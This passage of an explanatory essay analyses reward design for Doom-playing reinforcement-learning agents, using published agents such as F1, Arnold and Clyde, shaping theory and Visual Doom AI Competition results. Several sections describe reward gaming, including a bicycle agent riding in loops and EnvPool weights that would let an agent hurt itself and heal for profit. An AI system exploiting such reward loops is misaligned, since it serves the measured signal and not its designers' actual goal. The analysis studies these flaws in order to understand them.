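Suppose the teammate is winning comfortably and has a 0.1 chance of losing (r = 0.1). The team expects to gain 0.8 points if the shooter does nothing and 0.48 if the shooter fires. But firing raises the shooter's own score by 0.2 on average, so a player or agent that maximizes only its own score will fire. If the teammate is certain to lose, the team loses a point whether or not the shooter fires, so any chance of killing the opponent makes the shot worthwhile.

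N!tmod has several settings that change these calculations. One halves the damage to teammates, which lowers u. Another deals the same damage to the shooter, so a team kill may also kill the shooter. The server can automatically remove players if too large a share of their hits land on teammates. In Halo 2, a player who scores three frags a minute misses out on half a frag during the ten-second penalty.

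None of these settings deals with team kills that both players want. Kendle described competitive games without a self-kill command in which teammates shot each other at the right moment so they would all respawn together. A score penalty won't stop this when a coordinated attack is worth more than the points.

### Paying for the win

Designers could avoid most of these calculations by training an agent on the result of the match, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The value of a shot would then depend on the state of the match. Suppose a duel has time for one more rocket, with p at 0.5 and q at 0.3 as before. A player one frag behind has nothing to lose by firing, however high q is. A player one frag ahead should not fire, because another frag adds nothing and a self-kill loses the lead. Under frag scoring, both shots would be worth +0.2.

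Rewarding the agent for winning removes several distortions. An agent trained on its own frag count learns that it loses no points when an opponent kills it, even in a duel, where such a death is as bad as a self-kill. An agent rewarded for winning has reason to avoid both equally. It also has no reason to protect its K/D ratio by staying out of the fighting or, if the whole team shares the reward, to fire into a melee that its teammate is about to win. The designer does not have to estimate L, because a life is worth whatever it adds to the chance of winning.

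Agents would still kill themselves to deny frags or get refills, because both help to win matches. An agent that blew itself up to keep an opponent on 29 frags would be playing correctly. A designer who dislikes such play has to change the rules of the match, as Valve did.

This reward gives the agent very little feedback. In a two-minute game with one decision every three frames, the agent makes 1,400 decisions and receives a single result. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win at the end is worth less than a millionth of its full value at the start, so the designer would also have to raise the factor much closer to 1.

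Even frags can be too rare to learn from. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) reports that in ViZDoom's single-player Deathmatch scenario, killing a monster with the starting pistol takes several shots, and an agent that explores crudely seldom manages it. The researchers tried adding a reward of 0.1 for each hit and each item picked up. In *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, Wu and Tian (2017) found that a standard learning method performed poorly when trained directly on a competition map against eight of the game's built-in bots, so they had to start with weaker opponents on a simpler map.

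A reward given only for winning, which neither experiment tested, would be even sparser. A beginner that loses every match would receive zero whether it spent the two minutes hitting opponents or blowing itself up against walls, so it could not learn which was better.

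## The rewards used to train Doom agents

Because agents score so few frags early in training, most teams that trained Doom agents kept a reward for kills and added smaller rewards for health, ammunition and movement. These additions also changed how heavily a self-kill was penalized relative to the reward for a frag, sometimes by a large factor.

### Why frags alone teach so little

Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem through the way their agent, Arnold, learned. Arnold kept its million most recent frames in a memory and drew small batches from it at random. For each remembered step, a neural network estimated Q, the return that the agent could expect after taking a given action. Training then moved the estimate towards a target:

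target = r + γ × (highest Q at the next step)

Here r is the reward at that step. If the reward is the frag count, r is zero at almost every step, and the target is then just the network's own estimate for the next step. An untrained network's estimates are noise, so the targets carry real information only at the rare steps where the agent killed someone or blew itself up. If one step in 2,000 is like this, about one in every 60 batches of 32 steps contains one.

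Delay makes matters worse because the formula carries credit back only one step at a time. Arnold chose an action every five frames, or seven times a second, so a rocket fired at an opponent 700 units away landed seven decisions later. The network had to revisit the whole sequence repeatedly before it assigned a high value to the shot.

Self-kills are easier to learn from than kills of opponents, since they are frequent at first and the penalty follows the shot almost immediately. In *Clyde*, Ratcliffe, Devlin and colleagues (2017) trained an agent, also called Clyde, with +10 for a kill, −10 for a self-kill and +1 for picking up health, armour or ammunition. Its frag count was far below zero early in training, then climbed steeply and ended at around three frags per two-minute match. They attribute the climb to a dramatic fall in self-kills, so Clyde learned to stop killing itself well before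 it learned much about killing others. Ratcliffe and colleagues were not pleased that it improved so quickly, because this suggested that the network had settled on one strategy very early and spent the rest of training refining it.

Adding intermediate rewards doesn't always solve the problem. In the single-player experiment in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, small rewards for hits and pickups alone helped a little. The agent improved significantly only when the researchers also split it into a navigation network and a combat network, and forced it during training to shoot whenever an enemy was under the crosshair. Wu and Tian made frags themselves easier to get by starting their agent, F1, against opponents that had 40 health points, a pistol and a fifth of the speed of the final opponents.

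### The ammunition penalty

The first version of Arnold fired constantly, since an enemy might wander into the line of fire. Lample and Chaplot tried to stop this with a penalty for using ammunition, but the agent kept firing when the penalty was small and never fired when it was large.

They concluded that the agent could not reliably detect enemies, in which case no penalty for shooting would have taught it to fire only at enemies. Suppose that an enemy is in view a tenth of the time, that a rocket fired at such a moment kills one time in five, and that rockets fired at other times never kill. An agent that can't tell the two situations apart averages 0.02 kills per shot. With a reward of 1 per kill, it does best to fire all the time if the penalty per shot is below 0.02, and never to fire if the penalty is higher. An agent that recognises enemies does best to fire only when one is in view,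 for any penalty between 0 and 0.2.

Lample and Chaplot therefore left the reward unchanged for the time being and worked on the agent's ability to detect enemies. They modified the game to provide a label during training for whether an enemy was visible in each frame. The network learned to predict this label from the image while it was also learning Q. Both tasks used the same image-processing layers, so those layers learned to pick out enemies. Detection reached 90% accuracy within a few hours. After 65 hours of training on the map with only rocket launchers, the best K/D ratio was above 4 with the added prediction task and below 2 without it. The final reward still included a penalty for shooting. Lample and Chaplot report no separate test of that penalty with the improved network, so their diagnosis fits the evidence but is not fully established.

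Clyde behaved the same way. It fired as often as possible regardless of ammunition, and when its designers added a negative reward for shooting, it learned never to fire. Ratcliffe and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. At the start, nearly every shot brings a penalty and no kill, so the agent stops shooting and never gets the experience that would change its estimate of shooting's value. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent that recognises enemies poorly also needs more experience to learn that shooting them earns a reward.

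More recent work gives another reason not to blame the penalty alone. In *Gunner*, Sun and Zhang (2025) built on Arnold's design, deducting 0.2 for a shot and awarding 10 for a kill, so an agent could fire almost 50 rockets per kill and still gain more from the kill than it lost by shooting. Their agent normally fired freely. But when they kept the reward the same and replaced random actions with "noisy networks", which explore by randomly varying the network's own weights, the agent tended not to shoot. It started again, still under the same reward, once they added a "dueling network", which estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action.

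### Arnold's two rewards

The final version of Arnold used two networks with different rewards. The action network took over when an enemy was in view and the agent had ammunition. It earned reward for kills and for picking up health, weapons and ammunition, and lost reward when the agent killed itself, lost health or fired. The navigation network trained on a map without enemies, where it earned reward for picking up items and covering distance, and lost reward for walking on lava. The distance reward stopped the agent from spinning in place.

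Lample and Chaplot give the signs of these rewards but not their sizes, so the paper doesn't show how many pickups would make up for a self-kill. It does show how the agent performed against the game's built-in bots in 15 minutes on the rocket-launcher map:

| | Action network alone | With navigation network |
|---|---|---|
| Items picked up | 14 | 46 |
| Kills | 167 | 138 |
| Deaths | 36 | 25 |
| Self-kills | 15 | 10 |
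| K/D ratio | 4.64 | 5.52 |
| Kills minus self-kills | 152 | 128 |

The last row can be calculated from the others, but it shows the opposite result from the row above it. The navigation network improved Arnold's K/D ratio, which Lample and Chaplot used as their main measure, but lowered its frag count, the score used in the competition. They preferred the ratio partly because every self-kill counts as a death, so careless shooting lowers it. Because the ratio also favors "campers", players who wait in one spot, they reported kills as well. On three unfamiliar maps with a choice of weapons, navigation improved both the ratio and the average number of kills, which rose from 32 to 43. Self-kills also rose on these maps, from 0.3 to 1.3 per map, possibly because a more mobile agent found more rocket launchers.

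About 40% of Arnold's deaths on the rocket-launcher map were self-kills, with or without navigation. The share was similar for human players. Twenty people played against the same bots for three minutes each and averaged 3.6 self-kills among 8.3 deaths, compared with Arnold's 2.0 among 5.0. The humans had no shaped reward, so Arnold's self-kills may not be a failure of training. Lample and Chaplot attributed the humans' self-kills to the difficulty of aiming both quickly and accurately.

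### What dying costs

F1, the agent with which Wu and Tian won the known-map track of the 2016 competition, has the most fully documented reward of the early Doom agents:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Kill | +1 |
| Death of any kind | −1 |
| Each action | −0.008 |
| Each unit of health lost | −0.05 |
| Each unit of health from a medikit | +0.04 |
| Each unit of ammunition lost | −0.04 |
| Each unit of ammunition picked up | +0.15 |
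| Each action that leaves the agent close to where it was | −0.03 |
| Each unit of distance covered | +0.00009 |

F1 also earned something extra for picking up ammunition when it had almost run out.

The reward treats a self-kill the same as being killed by someone else. F1 therefore trained on something closer to kills minus all deaths than to the frag count the competition used to rank it. This did not necessarily hurt F1, because a player's own frag count leaves out much of the harm a death does.

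The penalty for lost health matters more than the penalty for death. If it applies to each health point lost, an agent that dies from full health loses 5 for the damage and only 1 for the death, and a kill makes up for just 20 points of damage. A rocket that kills an opponent but explodes 60 units from the shooter takes 68 health points from the shooter. It earns a full frag under Doom's scoring, but F1 would receive 1 for the kill and lose 3.4 for the damage.

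The weights may not have worked out quite like this. Wu and Tian looked for the situations where F1's network gave the highest and lowest expected returns. The highest was 0.97, when a rocket was about to hit an enemy. One of the low ones was −0.44, when F1 had run out of ammunition and met an enemy at a corner. At 0.05 per health point, even a one-in-five chance of dying from full health would lower the expected return by 1.2. Either the network badly underestimated the danger or the unit in the table is larger than a single point, perhaps because the training program rescaled health or the rewards.

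Wu and Tian penalized the agent 0.008 per action to encourage it to explore and meet more enemies. Over the 1,400 actions of a two-minute match, this adds up to 11.2, more than F1 earned from kills in an average match on the competition map. But an agent that respawns and plays until time runs out loses the same 11.2 whatever it does, so the penalty gives it no reason to prefer one way of playing to another. That would change if death ended the episode. The penalty for staying in place does depend on how the agent plays. It comes to 0.35 a second, so an agent that waits in ambush for three seconds loses about as much as it gets for a kill.

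Clyde's reward was much closer to the scoreboard. Kills and self-kills had equal and opposite values, and being killed carried no penalty. As one would predict from the frag count, Ratcliffe and colleagues saw no sign of self-preservation in Clyde's play, except that it moved around the map in a way that avoided self-kills.

Bhatti, Nardelli and colleagues (2016), in *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the simplest reward of all. Their agent fought monsters in an arena until it died, and at each step it received

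R = Δh/100 + Δk

where Δh is the change in its health since the last step and Δk is 1 if it has killed an opponent and 0 if it hasn't. Two kills in the same step count once. There is no term for self-kills or for death, but the agent pays for both through its health. A self-kill from 100 points costs 1, exactly as much as a kill earns, and a self-kill from 20 points costs 0.2.

Dividing each penalty by the value of a kill puts the rewards on a common scale. The table leaves out pickups and shots, and F1's units are assumed to be single health points.

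| Reward | Self-kill at 100 health | Killed at 100 health | Self-kill at 20 health | Killed at 20 health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frag count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clyde | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The figures in the self-kill columns also determine when an agent should take a risky shot. If a rocket kills the opponent with probability 0.5 and the shooter with probability 0.3, a healthy Clyde should fire because 0.5 is more than 0.3, but a healthy F1 should not, because its chance of killing the opponent would have to be six times its chance of killing itself. Under the reward of Bhatti and colleagues, an agent with 20 health points should fire even at a high risk to itself, if we ignore the future kills it would miss by dying.

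Sun and Zhang gave their agent, Gunner, a reward of −10 for a death and −12 for a self-kill. They don't specify whether a self-kill also counts as a death. If it does, it cancels the reward for 2.2 kills, and otherwise 1.2. Gunner still killed itself regularly. They compared it with five other agents in 15-minute matches, averaging the results of five runs, and it had both the most kills (345) and the most self-kills (33). The weakest agent killed itself only 23 times but had just 114 kills, so its self-kills were about twice as frequent as Gunner's relative to kills. A penalty of this size encourages an agent to aim better, but not to give up a weapon that brings ten kills for every self-kill.

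### When a cycle of events pays

When a designer adds small rewards, the agent may learn to collect them for their own sake. The risk is greatest when the agent can gain reward overall from a series of events that returns it to where it started, because it can then repeat the series until the match ends. In one well-known case outside Doom, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on every lap.

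Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the added reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer first chooses a potential, a function Φ that gives every state of the game a number. An agent's potential might be its health divided by 100. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward of

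F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original one. Their theorem states that the best policy under the original reward is then still the best, whatever potential the designer picks.

To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path, discounting each in the usual way:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, leaving only −Φ(s₀), provided that the game goes on indefinitely or ends in a state with a potential of zero. This term depends only on where the agent started, so the extra reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and can't change which one is best. Without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. For example, an agent that loses 60 health points and recovers them first loses 0.6 in reward and then gains 0.6.

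Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary, in the sense that any added reward that fails it may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the game. A reward for armour, for example, fails the condition but does no harm on a map without armour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result by working out all the changes to a reward that leave a given task's best policies unchanged.

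Bhatti and colleagues' health term almost has the required form. They made it symmetric so that the agent would not protect its health at the expense of killing opponents. Over a game, the term adds up to the agent's final health minus its initial health, divided by 100. An agent that starts with 100 health points and dies therefore receives a total of −1 from this term, however often it was hurt and healed in between.

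The term omits the factor γ in front of the new potential. The omission may be deliberate, and is at least useful, because Bhatti and colleagues wanted the agent to live longer. With discounting, a loss of 1 counts for less the later it comes, so the agent gains by postponing its death. The exact form of Ng and colleagues would remove this incentive, and the agent would value survival only for the kills it makes possible.

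Shaping that satisfies the theorem leaves the original reward's faults in place. If that reward counts only kills in a match with respawning, an agent can still gain by trading its life for a frag, whatever potential is used. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which none of these agents reached. An agent may still learn slowly from a reward that has the right form, and it may never discover a profitable loop in one that breaks the rule.

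### EnvPool's default weights

EnvPool is a software library that runs many copies of a game in parallel to speed up training. Its default reward for Doom agents gives each of the game's counters one weight for increases and another for decreases. This replaces ViZDoom's original reward for staying alive and penalty for death, which hurt training in preliminary tests, according to EnvPool's documentation.

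These are the results for the main events in a match between players:

| Event | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kills an opponent | 1 (frag count) + 1 (kill count) | +2 |
| An opponent kills the agent | −0.75 (death count) | −0.75 |
| The agent kills itself | −1.5 (frag count) − 0.75 (death count) | −2.25 |
| One rocket kills the agent and an opponent | 1 (kill count) − 0.75 (death count) | +0.25 |
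| The agent loses 100 health points | 100 × −0.003 | −0.3 |
| The agent gains 100 health points | 100 × 0.005 | +0.5 |

A kill is rewarded twice because EnvPool uses ViZDoom 1.3.0, in which the kill count includes other players. The penalty for a self-kill is three times the penalty for being killed, so the default reward preserves the scoreboard's distinction between the two, which F1's reward removed. Ignoring health, a shot at an opponent has a positive expected reward if its chance of killing the opponent is more than 1.125 times its chance of killing the shooter, compared with a factor of 1 under Doom's own rule.

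In the fourth row, one rocket kills both players, so the agent's frag count goes up by one and down by one in the same step. EnvPool compares the count only before and after the step, finds no change, and doesn't apply the 1.5 deduction for a self-kill. If both players were at full health, the smaller reward for damage dealt and penalty for health lost roughly cancel, and the agent gains about a quarter of a point even though its frag count is unchanged.

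The health reward breaks the rule of Ng and colleagues more plainly. An agent that loses 100 points of health and regains them ends in the same condition but with a net reward of 0.2. An agent at full health gains nothing from a medikit, so it has a reason to get hurt first. It could fire a rocket at a wall 60 units away, lose 68 points, walk to the nearest medikits and recover. Each round would add about 0.14, so 15 rounds would add slightly more than a kill. The net reward for armour is even larger. The agent receives 0.005 per point gained and loses 0.001 per point lost, so losing and regaining 100 points adds 0.4.

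Discounting limits the scheme because the loss comes before the gain. With γ at 0.99, the gain of 0.5 outweighs the loss of 0.3 only if it arrives within 50 steps, which is a little under six seconds at EnvPool's default of one action every four frames. The agent would need a map where medikits lie close to a safe wall and reappear quickly, and it would have to ignore opponents it could be shooting.

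An agent also regains health when it respawns, and it may earn 0.5 for the 100 points it receives, depending on how EnvPool's program handles the first step of a new life. The formula in the documentation suggests that it does, because it compares current health with health at the previous step and makes no exception for respawning, but confirming this would require checking the program's code or running a test. Dying lowers the agent's total reward either way. If the agent does earn the 0.5, being killed from full health reduces its reward by 0.55 in total instead of 1.05, and a self-kill reduces it by 2.05 instead of 2.55. Even an agent with one health point left would lose about 0.25 by letting an opponent kill it.

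The health term used by Bhatti and colleagues weights gains and losses equally, so an agent can't increase its reward by getting hurt and then healing. But the term would fail badly in a match with respawning if it counted the health restored at respawn. An agent that killed itself at full health would lose 1 and get 1 back when it returned, so its only loss would be the short wait. The problem didn't arise in their experiments because the game ended at death. A designer who uses a health term with respawning has to leave out the restored health or add a separate penalty for death or self-kills, as EnvPool does.

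Designers can make the same mistake with ViZDoom's own tools. According to ViZDoom's *DoomGame*, users have been able to set a reward per health point gained and a penalty per point of damage taken since version 1.3.0. Both are zero by default, and users set them separately, so they can end up unequal. Users can also get the sign wrong. In ViZDoom they enter the penalty for death as a positive number, and a negative one rewards the agent for dying. In EnvPool the weight for lost health has to be negative, so a user who types 0.003 instead of −0.003 rewards the agent for every point of damage it takes.

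All of these loops are theoretical incentives. EnvPool's documentation doesn't report an agent that hurt itself to collect health, and the weights alone can't show that one would. F1's behavior is a reason not to assume it. If a unit of ammunition is one rocket, F1 gained 0.15 for picking up a rocket and lost 0.04 for firing it, a net gain of 0.11. Collecting ten rockets and firing them at nothing would therefore have earned more reward than a kill. But Wu and Tian observed that their agents seldom picked up ammunition, even when they had none left, and got by because each respawn gave them a fresh supply.

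## Self-kills in the Doom competitions of 2016 to 2018

The agents F1, Arnold and Clyde learned from quite different rewards, but they played in the same matches in the 2016 Visual Doom AI Competition, and the organisers ranked them all by kills minus self-kills. Wydmuch and colleagues, who ran the competition, published every agent's kills, self-kills and deaths for 2016 and 2017. These figures are enough to work out who would have won under a different scoring rule and to test some explanations of why the agents blew themselves up so often.

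### The 2016 tracks

Each edition had two tracks. In 2016, each track consisted of twelve ten-minute matches. Track 1 used a single map that the agents' designers knew in advance, and the rocket launcher was the only weapon. Track 2 used three maps that the designers had never seen, with four matches on each. These maps had more open space, and the agents started with pistols and had to find better weapons.

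The game ran in real time, so an agent that took too long to decide missed frames. Dead agents respawned immediately, as far as possible from the others, and were invulnerable to attacks for the first two seconds.

Track 1 had nine entrants, one more than ViZDoom could then handle, so a different agent sat out each of the first nine matches. The two weakest agents also sat out the last three. The top seven agents in the table played for 110 minutes each and the bottom two for 80.

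| Agent (2016, Track 1) | Kills | Self-kills | Deaths | Frag count | Self-kills as share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 597 | 38 | 413 | 559 | 9% |
| Arnold | 532 | 119 | 217 | 413 | 55% |
| Clyde | 476 | 83 | 509 | 393 | 16% |
| TUHO | 424 | 112 | 465 | 312 | 24% |
| 5vision | 206 | 64 | 497 | 142 | 13% |
| ColbyMules | 222 | 91 | 516 | 131 | 18% |
| AbyssII | 217 | 99 | 542 | 118 | 18% |
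| WallDestroyerXxx | 13 | 143 | 315 | −130 | 45% |
| Ivomi | 149 | 727 | 838 | −578 | 87% |

The kills and self-kills add up to 4,312, the number of deaths, and the totals for the other three tracks of 2016 and 2017 also match. Any lava death must therefore have been counted as a self-kill, which is consistent with Doom's scoring rule. About a third of all deaths on Track 1 were self-kills, and half of those were Ivomi's.

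Ivomi killed itself every 6.6 seconds on average, but it killed opponents almost as often as 5vision, ColbyMules and AbyssII did. It made 149 kills in eight matches, or 18.6 per match, while the other three averaged between 18.7 and 20.2. Self-kills account for nearly all of the gap between AbyssII's 118 frags and Ivomi's −578. An agent that stood still and never fired would have scored zero and beaten both Ivomi and WallDestroyerXxx. Opponents also gained fewer frags from Ivomi than from AbyssII, killing it 1.4 times a minute rather than 4, because its own rockets usually killed it first.

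Oliver Dressler, who designed AbyssII, was a doctoral student in microfluidics with no background in machine learning. In Engadget's *Facebook and Intel reign supreme in 'Doom' AI deathmatch* (2016), he explained that an agent has to shoot to win, but that "nearly every moment" is the wrong time to shoot on a map full of small corridors.

Self-kills were much rarer on Track 2, where they made up 114 of 718 deaths. Wydmuch and colleagues attribute this to the agents using rocket launchers less. IntelAct won with 297 kills, 41 self-kills and 83 deaths. Arnold came second with 167 kills, 3 self-kills and only 5 deaths in two hours. TUHO finished third, although on the second map it killed itself 15 times and its opponents 9 times. In the match-by-match results from Poznan University of Technology, its scores on that map are 0, −1, −1 and −4.

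### Other winners under other rules

The next table gives the winner of each track under five scoring rules, with the winning score in brackets. Red Eclipse uses the three-point penalty.

| Scoring rule | 2016, Track 1 | 2016, Track 2 | 2017, Track 1 | 2017, Track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills only | F1 (597) | IntelAct (297) | Marvin (315) | Arnold4 and YanShi (275) |
| Kills minus self-kills (official) | F1 (559) | IntelAct (256) | Marvin (248) | Arnold4 (275) |
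| Kills minus three times self-kills | F1 (483) | IntelAct (174) | Axon (141) | Arnold4 (275) |
| Kills minus all deaths | Arnold (315) | IntelAct (214) | Marvin (102) | YanShi (89) |
| K/D ratio | Arnold (2.45) | Arnold (33.4) | Marvin (1.48) | YanShi (1.48) |

On Track 1 in 2016, F1 had both the most kills and the fewest self-kills, so no penalty for self-kills alone could have moved it out of first place. But a penalty of more than a third of a frag for every death would have put Arnold ahead. Under kills minus deaths, Arnold beats F1 by 315 to 184. Arnold finished second, 20 frags ahead of Clyde, but had 36 more self-kills, so Clyde would have overtaken it if each self-kill had subtracted more than about 1.6 frags. Wydmuch and colleagues doubt that Arnold and Clyde would finish in the same order if the matches were repeated.

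The closest result came on Track 2 in 2017, when Arnold4, a successor to Arnold, and YanShi had 275 kills each. Arnold4 never killed itself, but YanShi did so once on each of the first two maps, so Arnold4 took first place by 275 frags to 273. YanShi had 34 fewer deaths than Arnold4 and would have won under either rule that counts all deaths. In 2016, the frag count had kept Arnold out of first place.

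All of this assumes the agents would have played the same way. If the designers had known that every death would lower the score, they might have trained more cautious agents, and F1 might still have won.

### Arnold's crouch

In *Arnold*, Chaplot and Lample (2017) attributed their agent's second place to having trained it to optimise its K/D ratio, whereas the competition ranked agents by frags.

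The claim can't be literally true of Arnold's reward, which was a sum of terms for separate events. The K/D ratio is not such a sum, because one more kill adds 1 to the ratio of a player who has died once but only 0.1 to that of a player who has died ten times. Chaplot and Lample may have meant that they used the ratio to choose between versions of the agent.

Chaplot and Lample also thought that Arnold's high ratio itself was likely a result of crouching. Arnold crouched throughout the match, and many rockets missed it because none of the 2016 agents could aim up or down. Crouching also slowed Arnold, which they thought made it harder to follow enemies and aim at them, and so reduced its frags. A single hard-coded key press could therefore explain both the few deaths and the missing frags, whatever Arnold had been trained to optimise.

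The figures suggest that crouching explains Arnold's few deaths to other players better than training for a high K/D ratio does. A self-kill lowers the ratio just as much as any other death, so an agent trained for a high ratio should have learned to avoid both. Arnold killed itself 119 times, or 22 times for every 100 kills, compared with 17 for Clyde and 6 for F1. Only its number of deaths to other players was exceptional, at 98 compared with 353 to 443 for the six agents that played equally long.

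Track 1 allows a rough comparison before and after the 2017 ban on crouching, because F1 returned as a benchmark. The rates are per minute alive.

| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold, then Arnold2: killed by others | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| F1: killed by others | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Arnold, then Arnold2: self-kills | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| F1: self-kills | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Opponents had improved by 2017, and they killed F1 about one and a half times as often as before. They killed Arnold2 nearly five times as often as they had killed Arnold, while Arnold2's self-kill rate was close to Arnold's. One would expect this if the crouch had protected Arnold from other agents' rockets but not from its own. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the crouch, because Arnold2 had also learned to sidestep and no longer had a separate navigation network.

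### Ten seconds out of play

In 2017, all nine Track 1 finalists played in every match. Each track now had ten matches, and Track 2 used five unseen maps. Poznan University of Technology's *VDAIC 2017 @ CIG* (2017) listed the new ten-second respawn delay in rules last changed on 21 June. The final deadline was 31 July, so entrants could train with the delay for nearly six weeks.

The ten-second respawn delay was meant to encourage survival and to limit how many frags strong agents could collect from weak ones. In 2016, AbyssII died every 12 seconds on average and respawned immediately, so it could be killed again. With the delay, an agent that survives only 12 seconds at a time spends almost half of the match out of play.

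The faster an agent scores, the more frags it loses by waiting to respawn after a death. Marvin, the winner of Track 1, died 213 times and so spent about 2,130 of its 6,000 seconds waiting. It scored 248 frags in the remaining 3,870 seconds, or about 0.64 frags every ten seconds. In 2016, an agent killed by an opponent had lost only its position and equipment, but now each such death also lost Marvin about 0.64 frags of expected score. A self-kill lost it about 1.64, because it also deducted a frag.

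| Agent (2017, Track 1) | Kills | Self-kills | Deaths | Frag count | Frags per ten seconds alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin | 315 | 67 | 213 | 248 | 0.64 |
| Arnold2 | 314 | 69 | 291 | 245 | 0.79 |
| Axon | 252 | 37 | 278 | 215 | 0.67 |
| TBoy | 229 | 31 | 330 | 198 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 179 | 15 | 290 | 164 | 0.53 |
| YanShi | 246 | 88 | 273 | 158 | 0.48 |
| DoomNet | 179 | 40 | 280 | 139 | 0.43 |
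| Turmio | 209 | 77 | 280 | 132 | 0.41 |
| AlphaDoom | 139 | 30 | 281 | 109 | 0.34 |

The delay probably decided the winner. Arnold2 scored faster than Marvin while it was alive, but it died 78 more times and so spent 13 more minutes waiting. Suppose that an agent scores r frags and dies d times per second alive, and that each death is followed by a wait of T seconds. Over a total of M seconds, its expected score is

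frags = Mr / (1 + dT)

With no delay, the rates in the table would give Arnold2 476 frags and Marvin 384. Marvin scores higher only if the delay is longer than about nine seconds. In practice, a shorter delay would also have changed the rates by putting more opponents on the map at any one time, but that would have helped both agents.

Marvin survived by collecting far more medikits and armour than anyone else. Opponents hit it more often than any other agent but killed it least often. The delay therefore rewarded survival, as the organisers had hoped. It's less clear that it changed how any agent played, since it could have favoured agents that were already cautious. Applying the same formula to Track 1 in 2016 cuts F1's lead over Arnold from 146 frags to about 33, although neither agent had trained with a delay.

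### Poor aim, poor perception or a poor incentive

Wydmuch and colleagues were disappointed that the agents on Track 1 killed themselves about as often in 2017 as in 2016. The rate was 0.88 self-kills per minute alive in 2016 and 0.94 in 2017, so the organisers were right that the agents had become no safer with a rocket launcher. The total fell from 749 to 454, but the agents of 2017 spent nearly half of their matches waiting to respawn. Both 2016 figures exclude Ivomi.

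The organizers attributed the self-kills to poor aim and a poor grasp of the surroundings. This explanation can be partly tested, because in 2017 they extended the game engine to record how many attacks each agent made, how many of those damaged an opponent, and how many it made while another player was in view. On Track 1 the attacks were presumably almost all rockets.

| Agent (2017, Track 1) | Attacks | Damaged an opponent | Opponent in view | Self-kills per 100 attacks |
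|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBoy | 1,901 | 13.9% | 35.4% | 1.6 |
| F1 | 587 | 29.5% | 49.8% | 2.6 |
| AlphaDoom | 971 | 17.5% | 53.2% | 3.1 |
| Axon | 918 | 27.3% | 47.9% | 4.0 |
| Marvin | 1,654 | 23.5% | 51.6% | 4.1 |
| DoomNet | 690 | 29.7% | 63.8% | 5.8 |
| Arnold2 | 1,148 | 32.8% | 64.3% | 6.0 |
| YanShi | 1,404 | 22.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 |
| Turmio | 928 | 27.8% | 56.5% | 8.3 |

Across the nine agents, self-kills per attack rose with accuracy (correlation 0.55) and with the share of attacks made with an opponent in view (0.53). TBoy, the least accurate agent, had the fewest self-kills per attack. Nine agents are too few to establish a trend, but these figures do not support the organisers' explanation that inaccurate shooting was the main cause of self-kills.

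A plausible reason for the pattern is that a rocket fired at a nearby opponent is likely to hit the opponent and also to hurt the shooter, while one fired down a long empty corridor is wasted but harmless. Whether a rocket kills its shooter depends on how far it flies before it explodes, which the engine's statistics don't include. The agents may well have been bad at judging their distance from walls, which would fit the second half of the organisers' explanation, but the recorded "detection precision" concerns only whether an opponent was visible.

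Unnecessary shooting must still have contributed to the self-kills. Human players hardly ever fire without seeing an enemy, according to Wydmuch and colleagues, whereas the agents did so about half the time. Each rocket fired this way carried some risk of killing the agent that fired it and had little chance of killing an opponent. F1, which fired the fewest rockets, also had the fewest self-kills.

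The weapon and the map made a much larger difference. In 2017, the agents killed themselves 0.4 times per 100 attacks on Track 2, compared with 4.5 on Track 1. YanShi's self-kills fell from 88 on Track 1 to 2 on Track 2, though its code differed partly between the tracks. Turmio played very badly on the first Track 2 map, where it had an opponent in view for only 8% of its attacks and did damage with only 2%, but it killed itself just 5 times in 873 attacks. The scoring rule and the respawn delay were the same on both tracks, so they can't explain the difference.

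The scoring rule may still be partly to blame, because a one-frag penalty may be too small to make an agent careful with rockets. On Track 1 in 2017, agents made about 20 kills and 4.5 self-kills per 100 attacks. By the formula p − sq, where p is kills per attack, s is the penalty in frags and q is self-kills per attack, an average attack was worth +0.16 frags under Doom's rule and would still have been worth +0.07 with a three-frag penalty. Firing less would therefore have raised an agent's score only if it had known which shots to skip. Among the 2016 agents, only Ivomi and WallDestroyerXxx lost more frags by firing than they gained. Ivomi would have done fairly well under a reward for kills alone, but Wydmuch and colleagues list only its algorithm, so it is unknown whether such a reward caused its losses.

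Clyde's designer, Dino Ratcliffe, told Engadget that the agent still killed itself occasionally because its training had been cut short. He said a power supply had blown up 24 hours before the deadline, when Clyde had learned from 30 million of the planned 80 million frames. He considered the fully trained version far stronger. But Ratcliffe and colleagues later suspected that Clyde had settled on its strategy too early, in which case another 50 million frames might not have removed the remaining self-kills.

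### How often people blow themselves up

Lample and Chaplot tested human players against the game's built-in bots. These players killed themselves 1.2 times a minute, more often than the average competition agent in either year, excluding Ivomi.

Lample and Chaplot also had people play against Arnold directly, in five-minute games on the same map:

| | Human | Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| Kills | 5.5 | 8.0 |
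| Self-kills | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Deaths | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Kills minus self-kills | 2.3 | 7.5 |

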